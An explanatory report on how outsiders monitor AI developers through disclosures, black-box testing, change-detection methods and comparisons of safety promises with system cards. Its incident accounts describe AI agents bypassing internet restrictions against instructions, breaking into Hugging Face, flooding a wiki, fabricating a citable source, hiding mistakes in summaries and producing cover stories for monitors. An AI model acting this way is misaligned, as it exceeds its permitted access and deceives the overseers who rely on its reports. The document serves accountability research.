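# How outsiders monitor and influence AI developers that control their own records and releases

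## What the developer controls and what outsiders need to know

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced AI models. It holds the records of how it trained and tested those models and of what they did in use. The outsiders who have to judge the models are assessors (organisations that test models or examine a developer's practices), campaign groups, journalists, regulators, legislatures and courts. They monitor a developer by trying to find out what its models do and how the company handles them, and they influence it by getting it to act differently. Interest in both grew in 2026, after OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents of their own, months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

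Much of the difficulty is in finding out such things as whether an unreleased model acted against its instructions last month. The answer is public in one case because the developer, OpenAI, disclosed it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI was using only internally and that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on a public benchmark in which entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions tell entrants to post to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got past restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, and posted its results to GitHub.

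The GitHub entry was public, and rival entrants cited it in several later record submissions. But readers could not learn from the entry alone that a private instruction had forbidden it. That instruction was in OpenAI's transcript of the run, along with the evidence that the model had got around its restrictions. A transcript is the stored record of a model run, including its inputs, outputs, actions and, where the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. To establish which version of the model was involved, an investigator would need the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one point in its training, which OpenAI also holds. Only OpenAI could document its decisions to pause and later restore staff access to the model. When it published its account on 20 July, some staff had already had access again for several weeks. An outsider who asked at the time would have had only the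 public GitHub page, and no particular reason to find it odd.

### Records, releases and disclosures

A developer controls its records first by choosing what to log. In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a former OpenAI employee advises readers to assume that a company cannot see all the ways its staff use its models unless it specifically says that it can. The former employee asks companies, at a minimum, to log all internal use of their most advanced models and review the logs afterwards. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says it does something similar for its coding agents and monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. The developer also decides how long to keep its logs, so an investigator who requests a transcript after forty days will not get it if the developer deletes transcripts after thirty.

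A developer may keep a transcript that nobody has read. In one case that OpenAI published in September 2026, a model needed a source to cite for an answer about the size of lakes, so it uploaded its own file to the internet. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery to 25 May 2026, while The Indian Express dates what looks like the same upload to October 2025. If it is the same one, the upload went unnoticed for about seven months. A developer can therefore say in good faith that it knows of no such case when its records contain one. The right to search those records matters because an outsider who may only question staff learns only what the staff thought to look for.

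The developer decides which version of a model to release, when to release it, and how long to use it internally first. After release, other parties also have evidence about it. Stein and Dunlop (2024) explain in *Safe beyond sale* that cloud hosts know which businesses have built the model into their products, the makers of those products see how people use them, and users and affected people see some of the harm. Internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model that it has not released, gives outsiders none of this evidence. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the internal version is often less restricted. Companies run "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and may let them read private code or launch training runs.

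By late 2026 the gap between internal and released models was wide. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that staff were debating whether to reserve such models for internal use. In the same month OpenAI released two other models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). When a developer withholds a model out of caution, outsiders lose most of their evidence about it, while the developer's own staff may go on using it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI likewise acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of internal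 development and testing grow as models become more capable.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists what outsiders need to know about an internally deployed model. The list includes which tasks the model does, whether it typically runs for seconds or for days before a human steers it, and what share of the changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews. It also includes who has access to the model and whether the developer has tried to get the model to fool its monitors. The paper counts released models as internally deployed if the developer uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or safety testing.

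The developer controls what it discloses, when, and in what words. Most of its disclosures appear in two kinds of document, system cards and safety frameworks. A system card comes out with a model and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and what it will do when they appear. In its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI sets capability thresholds and promises not to deploy models that cross them until it has built sufficient safeguards. Outsiders need to find out whether "deploy" in any such promise includes internal use.

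On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six cases of misalignment, which it defines broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's description of its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited until it could collect several cases in one report, or had included them in a new model's system card. Financial Express dates the discovery of several of the six cases to 25 May, about sixteen weeks before publication. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI now aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within twelve, but complex cases have no fixed timetable.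 OpenAI's own staff classify the cases, so the company could delay an embarrassing one by treating it as complex, without breaking any rule.

How a developer classifies an incident can determine whether it discloses the incident at all. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites, including an old wiki for software developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the company treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security matter because it affected a third party, and the wiki episode as something closer to a research finding. The Next Web accepts that the distinction is real, but OpenAI made it alone, about its own agents, before anyone else knew there was one to make.

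### Obtaining, verifying, changing

Outsiders want to obtain information from a developer, verify it, and change what the developer does. People often treat these aims as one. In the wiki case, all three happened within days. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) recounts how researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, obtaining the information without asking OpenAI for it. Others could check the researchers' claim against that history because it was outside OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI then acknowledged the episode. The day after the researchers published, the company said it would produce disclosure rules.

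More often, outsiders get information, verification or change without the other two. The report by Mills provides information that is quite possibly accurate, but a reader cannot question two dozen unnamed people or examine the models they describe. Change can also happen without verification. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. People who had called for a pause got one, but a halt in training is hard to see from outside, and they depend on OpenAI for its dates and scope.

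Outsiders who confuse disclosure, verification and influence make bad agreements with developers. A developer may agree to publish more without letting anyone check what it publishes, or open its files to an assessor without promising to act on the findings.

### Four tests for a record

If an outsider obtains evidence such as a transcript, a test result, or a summary of incidents, how much they can conclude from it depends on four things.

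A record is authentic if it still reads as it did when the system first stored it. If only the developer has held the file, an outsider cannot tell whether it has been changed by reading it. Rerunning the model is a poor substitute. When OpenAI replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, it warned that the model might not repeat the same action, partly because of chance and partly because the reconstruction was imperfect. A record can also be authentic without being true. In one of the September cases, Financial Express reports, an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 of the summaries it wrote so that it could resume long tasks. In another case, models in training wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes from the user. Even an exact copy of such a summary would mislead. Written reasoning would too, if Mills's sources are right that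 the most advanced internal models sometimes produce a cover story for whoever is monitoring them.

A record is complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. Completeness is probably the hardest of the four to establish, because outsiders have to reason about material they haven't seen. IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes* notes that OpenAI said its six reports were not a comprehensive account of known cases or current investigations, or evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the reports whether the six cases are most of the total or a tiny fraction of it.

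Outsiders need to know whether a record concerns the model actually in use. A system card describes a model at launch, as OpenAI says in a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, and companies keep changing models after that. Kwon and Casper expect internal models to change even faster, since no customer needs them to stay stable. In the GitHub case, OpenAI trained the model to hold on to its instructions over long runs and added new monitoring before restoring access. A faithful transcript of the original run would therefore show what an earlier version did under weaker safeguards. It would be the right record for establishing what happened in that run, but weak evidence of what the model would do today.

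An outside assessor may be barred by contract from publishing any of its findings, even if it had full access. The reports that developers owe under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI go to the authorities rather than the public, as The Next Web points out. A regulator can still act on a confidential report, but voters, customers and other researchers have to rely on the regulator's account of it.

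Much also depends on who examines the material. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* lists six requirements for effective outside scrutiny: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise.

### Why developers withhold material

Developers have real reasons for confidentiality, and Charnock and colleagues, who want more disclosure, accept several of them. Disclosing how a developer divides computing power between internal and public models reveals its research strategy, and competitors who learn of a large shift towards internal use may speed up their own work. A detailed account of safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, to evade them. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) observe in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that people put personal information into their prompts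 and expect it to stay private. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom. A full description of how a model did something harmful may also help others cause the same harm.

A developer can have good reasons for secrecy and still withhold what outsiders most need to know, because sensitive and important facts tend to be in the same file. The transcript of the GitHub run presumably contains the weakness that let the model out, and OpenAI had good reason to keep that weakness secret until it had fixed it. The date of the run, the number of similar runs and the name of the person who approved putting the model back into use would not help an attacker. A developer that withholds the whole file because of one page also hides these facts, and outsiders who have not seen the file cannot tell whether the reason for secrecy applies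 to one page or all of them.

Charnock and colleagues list damage to reputation alongside intellectual property among developers' concerns. Outsiders can't tell which of the two is behind a refusal, so it helps if the developer gives its reason. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on what they disclose, includes a question about what the company pays for licensed data. A developer can earn the point by saying that its contracts forbid an answer, but OpenAI gave no information and scored zero.

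Charnock and colleagues suggest partial remedies: high-level public summaries, short delays before publication, and fuller disclosure to regulators or to trusted third parties under non-disclosure agreements. They admit that developers would still run the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads, though that risk seems to be more the purpose of disclosure than a flaw in it. Non-disclosure agreements give assessors access to material but require them to give up, at least in part, their freedom to publish. Stein and colleagues warn that in other industries where governments have promised companies full confidentiality, conflicts have arisen between commercial interests and public safety.

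### Who is asking

How much a refusal matters depends on who receives it.

| Outsider | What it can ask for | What it can do after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Models, records and staff time, on terms the developer accepts | Withdraw, or report the refusal if its contract allows |
| Campaign group | Answers to its questions | Publicise the refusal, complain to a regulator, organise customers or voters |
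| Journalist | Comment from the company; documents and accounts from staff and victims | Publish without the company's answer |
| Regulator | The reports and records that its governing law covers | Order the company to produce them, fine it or sue, where that law gives the power |
| Legislature | Testimony and documents | Compel witnesses and papers where its rules allow; change the law |
| Court | Evidence relevant to a case before it | Order a party to produce the evidence and penalise disobedience |

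Assessors, campaign groups and journalists can start immediately, but they depend on goodwill or on finding another source. Stein and colleagues note that voluntary arrangements are also weak because the companies that share the most are the ones that chose to. Regulators, legislatures and courts may be able to compel an answer, but a court has to wait for somebody to bring a case, and a regulator has to know enough to ask for the right thing. Kwon and Casper call this circular because oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. In the month when the GitHub entry appeared, even a regulator with every power in the table would have had little reason to ask for the transcript behind it.

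## Testing released models from the outside

Anyone with an account can test a released model without the developer's help. With public access, a tester can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but can't see its training, its logs or its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Testers can type into a chat product or use an API, which lets their own programs send prompts and collect answers.

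Outsiders with public access can find out whether a model can do a task, which requests it refuses, and whether it does something harmful when a user rewords a refused request. One harmful answer is enough to prove that the model can produce one. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least this much access because it gives them concrete evidence about the system. They add that the same methods work whatever is inside the model, and that this access is less risky than deeper access.

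### A test from start to finish

Suppose a campaign group wants to know whether a model has become more willing to help people track an ex-partner's phone. The group writes 200 requests, some blunt and some disguised as worries about a lost device, and does not change them afterwards. It also defines in advance what counts as helping, so that nobody can change the definition after reading the answers.

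The group then sends each request several times, each time in a fresh conversation. It needs the repeats because language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and the group keeps this setting fixed if the service allows. The group saves the full answers as a baseline, along with the date, the model's name and the settings. Three months later, it sends the same requests in the same way. People who don't know which answers are new score both sets, and the group compares the two rates.

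When the group publishes its results, it gives the dates, settings, scoring rule and counts so that others, including the developer, can repeat the test. It should probably keep some of the requests private. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. If the model later improves on the published requests but not on the private ones, such a narrow change is the most likely explanation.

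### How many answers a tester needs

Say the model helped in 2% of the baseline answers and 4% of the later ones. The difference could be luck. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and should detect a real change of the expected size at least 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. To tell a 2% rate from a 4% rate on those terms, the group needs this many answers from each version:

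n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% and 80% requirements. The second bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the group hopes to detect. With 200 requests, the group needs about six answers to each to support a conclusion about those requests. To support a claim about all requests of this kind, the group would need many more different requests, because answers to the same request tend to be alike.

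Measuring rare failures takes many more answers. When the rates are small, the number of answers needed per version to detect a doubling is roughly 24 divided by the lower rate. Detecting a rise from one failure in 10,000 to two in 10,000 takes about 235,000 answers per version. Even if the group sees no failures in 1,140 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.26% at 95% confidence, or 2,600 failures per million answers.

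A tester with automatic scoring can perhaps afford 235,000 short chat answers, but agents that work alone for hours take much longer to test. If each run takes a day, 1,140 runs would take more than three years of running time per version, though a tester with enough money could do many runs at once. In practice, testers look for rare failures by searching for the inputs that cause them. A successful search proves that the failure exists, but gives little idea of how often ordinary users will encounter it.

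### Detecting silent changes

A tester may also want to know whether the model has changed at all, whatever the change does to its refusals. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem: given two piles of answers, could the same model have written both? Their preferred test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which the two texts match. It then calculates

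distance = average match within pile A + average match within pile B − 2 × average match between A and B

If the same model wrote the answers in piles A and B, an answer from A should resemble those in B about as much as it resembles the others in A, so the distance between the piles should be close to zero. To see how large a distance chance alone would produce, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two new piles many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the original piles came from different models or different set-ups.

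Gao and colleagues first tried this on models they had altered themselves, for instance by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it would typically miss about one alteration in four. They then audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed as much as a different model would have.

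The results are old and concern companies that host other people's models, so they are little evidence of how the big developers behave now. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and sceptics can repeat the work because the code and a large set of answers are public.

A single audit is cheap, but checking a model for changes every hour can be expensive. One project ran standard benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run hourly checks for about 14 cents a year per model, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. The researchers send the single letter "x" and ask for one token back, together with its log probabilities, which show how likely the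 model was to choose each of several tokens. These scores vary from one request to the next, so the researchers compare averages. In laboratory trials, they could detect a single step of extra training.

The researchers watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and none occurred at the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, so without the provider's help the researchers knew roughly when something had changed but not what. Providers can also withhold the scores. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned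 them.

A newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), detects changes to a model from its answers alone. It uses prompts after which two tokens are tied as the model's first choice. At temperature T, the odds between two tokens with scores a and b are e^((a − b)/T), so a tie gives even odds. If an update changes one score by 0.01, the odds hardly move at a temperature of 1. At 0.001 they become about 22,000 to 1, so a token that used to appear half the time almost never appears. The researchers found prompts that produce such ties for roughly three-quarters of the 131 endpoints they tried.

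They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, collecting three answers a day to each of up to five prompts, and saw eight lasting changes. Only one has been confirmed, by Together AI's public changelog, which shows that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with twice as many parameters.

The paper cites a case where this kind of monitoring might have been useful. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the worst point affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. But because most requests were unaffected even then, a monitor that sends a handful of prompts a day could easily have missed the faults too.

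### Substitution

A provider may also name one model and serve another, such as a smaller or quantized model that costs less to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the obvious ways to detect this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and got poor results. Asking a model what it is reveals at best its family and maker, and the provider can change the answer with a hidden instruction. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, when distinguishing full models from quantized copies. Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when the quantized version answered only a fifth of the requests.

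A provider may also recognise a tester's queries and treat them differently. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method works reliably against a determined provider. They see more promise in hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of which software it is running, but the provider would have to agree to offer it.

Researchers have recently focused more on false accusations. An honest provider chooses a temperature, a default system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) and its own hardware, and usually documents none of these choices. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an audit that compares a service with a single reference set-up will misclassify these choices as substitution.

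Outside tests detect some changes to a model more reliably than others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, a 2026 paper, presents a method for auditing gateways that resell models. The method raised an alarm 78% of the time for a different base model, 61% for the same model with a different level of reasoning effort, and 8% for a small change in temperature. An alarm therefore gives a tester reason to question the provider, but not yet to accuse it of fraud.

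A researcher who tests a model through a reseller may publish findings about the wrong model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports on three "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 to people who face high prices or regional restrictions. Answers from these APIs often differed from those of the official services, and at some endpoints the evidence pointed to false claims about the model.

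### Downloadable weights and hosted models

The stronger tests for substitution need a genuine copy of the model for comparison. *API-TAIL* assumes that the tester can run one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes the same assumption, so its test works only with open models.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can all test the same file, so two laboratories that disagree about results need not wonder whether they had the same model. Outsiders can still test it in five years, because the developer cannot alter their copies or cut off their access. They can also examine the model's internal workings or train it further to see whether harmful abilities return. Their findings may not hold for a hosted version, because the hosting company may quantize the model or add filters and instructions, as the flagged Llama endpoints suggest.

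Someone testing a hosted model whose weights are secret sees only its answers, and often has little control over how the service produces them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify such models from the summaries of their reasoning that some services display. Otherwise, the tester can only compare the model with its own past behavior. This can show that the model changed between March and June, but not that the March version was the one the developer had tested for its system card.

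### What answers cannot show

Testers with only public access can't find out what an unreleased model does, how a developer trained a model or what the developer's staff use it for. They also can't see all the safeguards on a released model, because a developer can set looser filters for some customers, and an ordinary account shows only the filters that apply to it.

A refusal is similarly ambiguous because it may come from the model or from a separate filter that checks requests and answers. Casper and colleagues point out that an outsider cannot study the filter on its own. If the filter produces all the refusals, the product is much more dangerous for customers who use it without the filter.

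Casper and colleagues argue that outsiders can't fully test a released model just by querying it. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so the results depend on testers' guesses about which ones matter. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't guarantee, without further assumptions, that there are no others. The researchers want auditors to have "white-box" access, which lets them inspect the model's internal calculations and train it further, and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

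Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A tester with public access can ask the same questions as a conservative and as a liberal, and compare the answers. An auditor with white-box access can check whether the user's politics can be read from the model's internal state. If they can't be, that is better evidence that the model won't pander to the user than any number of sample conversations. Casper and colleagues admit that the techniques for reading internal states are imperfect, and the example assumes that if the auditor can't find the information, it isn't there.

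Cen and Alur fairly point out that a system's answers show how it behaves in practice, which is what users care about. But Cen and Alur go too far in calling this guaranteed, because it holds only if the provider treats the tester like any other customer.

### Access, data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured experimentally how much deeper access to a model helps an auditor, compared with more queries or more computing power to analyse the answers. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing tasks, and varied all three resources. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's outputs. Higher levels added the model's scores and then its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation.

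The first task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 with moderately large probes. This is expected because the gap is calculated from the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

In the second job, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they ranked a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes that saw only the final predictions stayed at about 0.50 no matter how many queries or how much computing power they had. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, and the first hidden layer another 0.05.

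The third job was to spot lies by four open-weight language models. The average score, on the same scale, was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Further layers added almost nothing on average. But the probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. Their average score with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and in some cases extra data or access lowered the score.

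These experiments support Casper and colleagues more strongly when the developer may be doctoring the model's answers than when the auditor only wants to measure them. They also suggest that a developer that won't open its model to a fairness audit could offer a much larger allowance of queries instead, and that the auditor might lose little by accepting.

I would not expect the exact numbers to hold in a real audit. The first two jobs used small artificial classifiers with five input variables each, and the third used benchmark data. The probes also learned from examples that the researchers had already labelled as honest or not, and an assessor testing a new model may not have such examples. But someone with a better method might learn more from the same access.

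### Permission to test

The campaign group's 200 test requests look to the developer just like real attempts to track somebody's phone. A developer that enforces its terms of service may close the account partway through the test, and a tester who continues with another account may risk a lawsuit.

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, asked developers for two commitments. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action by the company, provided that the researchers followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect the same research from account closures. The paper's most important condition was that the company should not decide at its "sole discretion" who had acted in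 good faith. A tester who had just embarrassed a company would have little reason to rely on its promise if the company could make that decision alone. According to the paper, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to do so at the time.

The proposal wasn't binding. Goyal and colleagues still cite it in November 2026 among work on the obstacles to auditing, but that doesn't show what any particular developer now allows. Testers need to check the current terms, including who judges good faith and whether the protection keeps them from losing their accounts as well as from being sued.

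A provider can also make testing harder without changing its terms. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter. This blocked the one-token test there, but the test still worked on OpenAI's own API. Chauvin and colleagues do not establish why OpenAI made the change. Some restrictions do have a security purpose. Cai and colleagues report that several large providers removed or limited a feature after researchers showed that they could use it to reconstruct a model's full scores.

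## Comparing a developer's promises with what it publishes

Developers make promises in their safety frameworks and later publish system cards, which should show that they kept those promises. Anyone can compare the two, including campaign groups that cannot test the models themselves. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that describes itself as an AI industry watchdog, did this with OpenAI's documents twice in 2026 and both times accused the company of breaking California law.

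The watchdog starts by copying out one promise, with the date and version of the framework, since developers revise these documents. The promise has to be specific enough to check, such as a promise to publish a particular assessment at a model's launch rather than one to "take safety seriously". The watchdog then looks for the system card or other release in which the developer should have kept the promise, saves a copy, and notes what is missing and where it looked. Next it asks the developer to explain, since the assessment may be in another document or the promise may not have covered this model. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the watchdog publishes the comparison or complains to an authority. In California that authority is the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, a state law that has required the largest developers to follow their own frameworks since January 2026.

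### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to launch with a High cybersecurity rating under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation. According to the group, OpenAI had promised special safeguards to prevent any model with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, but did not appear to have put them in place before deployment.

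OpenAI had already published its defence in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company wrote that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that OpenAI had to apply the safeguards to any internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

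A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. The spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that the company's internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

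OpenAI may well have meant this all along. But its system card makes it hard to be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy. In the card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for this ability and had relied on substitutes. It also wrote that the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis.

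OpenAI also treated two uncertainties in opposite ways. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence to the contrary. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading. It did some monitoring of internal use, but only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

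### GPT-6 Astra and the missing assessments

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it named as the one California law requires. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of increasing risk. A model at the second tier for loss of control can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the third tier, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control.

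In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's second allegation, that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra since publishing the framework, but had not published a tier in any category for any of them. The system cards had no sections for the four categories. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53 during the year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that the law lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules.

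OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices align with specific regulations. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Readers can translate some of these ratings into tiers, because OpenAI describes the second tier for cyber offence in nearly the same words as High. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control, so readers have no rating to translate for that risk.

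OpenAI's promise is looser than the allegation suggests. In the governance framework, OpenAI promises to publish details of its risk assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches", but it doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for every category. It estimates risks by tier only "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI could therefore argue that it broke no promise by leaving out the tiers. Leaving out loss of control altogether would be harder to justify, since OpenAI lists it among the risks it currently estimates. A developer that gets into trouble over a precise promise may respond by writing a vaguer one, which SB 53 seems to allow.

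### What the Attorney General has done

In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any possible investigation. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since acted against OpenAI over a different matter, the attack on Hugging Face. He opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), though IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates the subpoena to October. He sued the company on 16 November.

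The suit has two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Bonta wants court orders, civil penalties and any profits that OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. The reported allegations concern how OpenAI tested its agents, not the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex or the missing tiers for Astra, so the suit does not settle either of the Midas Project's complaints. But the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a claim under it could perhaps rest on a breach of SB 53. No court has ruled on the claims.

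According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, whereas its published September reports on misalignment described six cases. But the office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

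In the same month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The newsletter writer thezvi observes that none of their projects involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Outsiders who compare the company's documents still do most of that checking.

### Scoring companies

Scorecards apply the same kind of reading to many companies and questions. Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators of what a developer discloses, each worth a point. OpenAI, for example, scored zero on the indicator for disclosing the cost of its licensed data. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. In that last edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may be due to Stanford CRFM changing the indicators and adding companies.

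The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic got the highest grade in each of the first three editions, a C in December 2024 and a C+ in both 2025 editions. In December 2025, no company got higher than a D for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of systems at least as capable as people.

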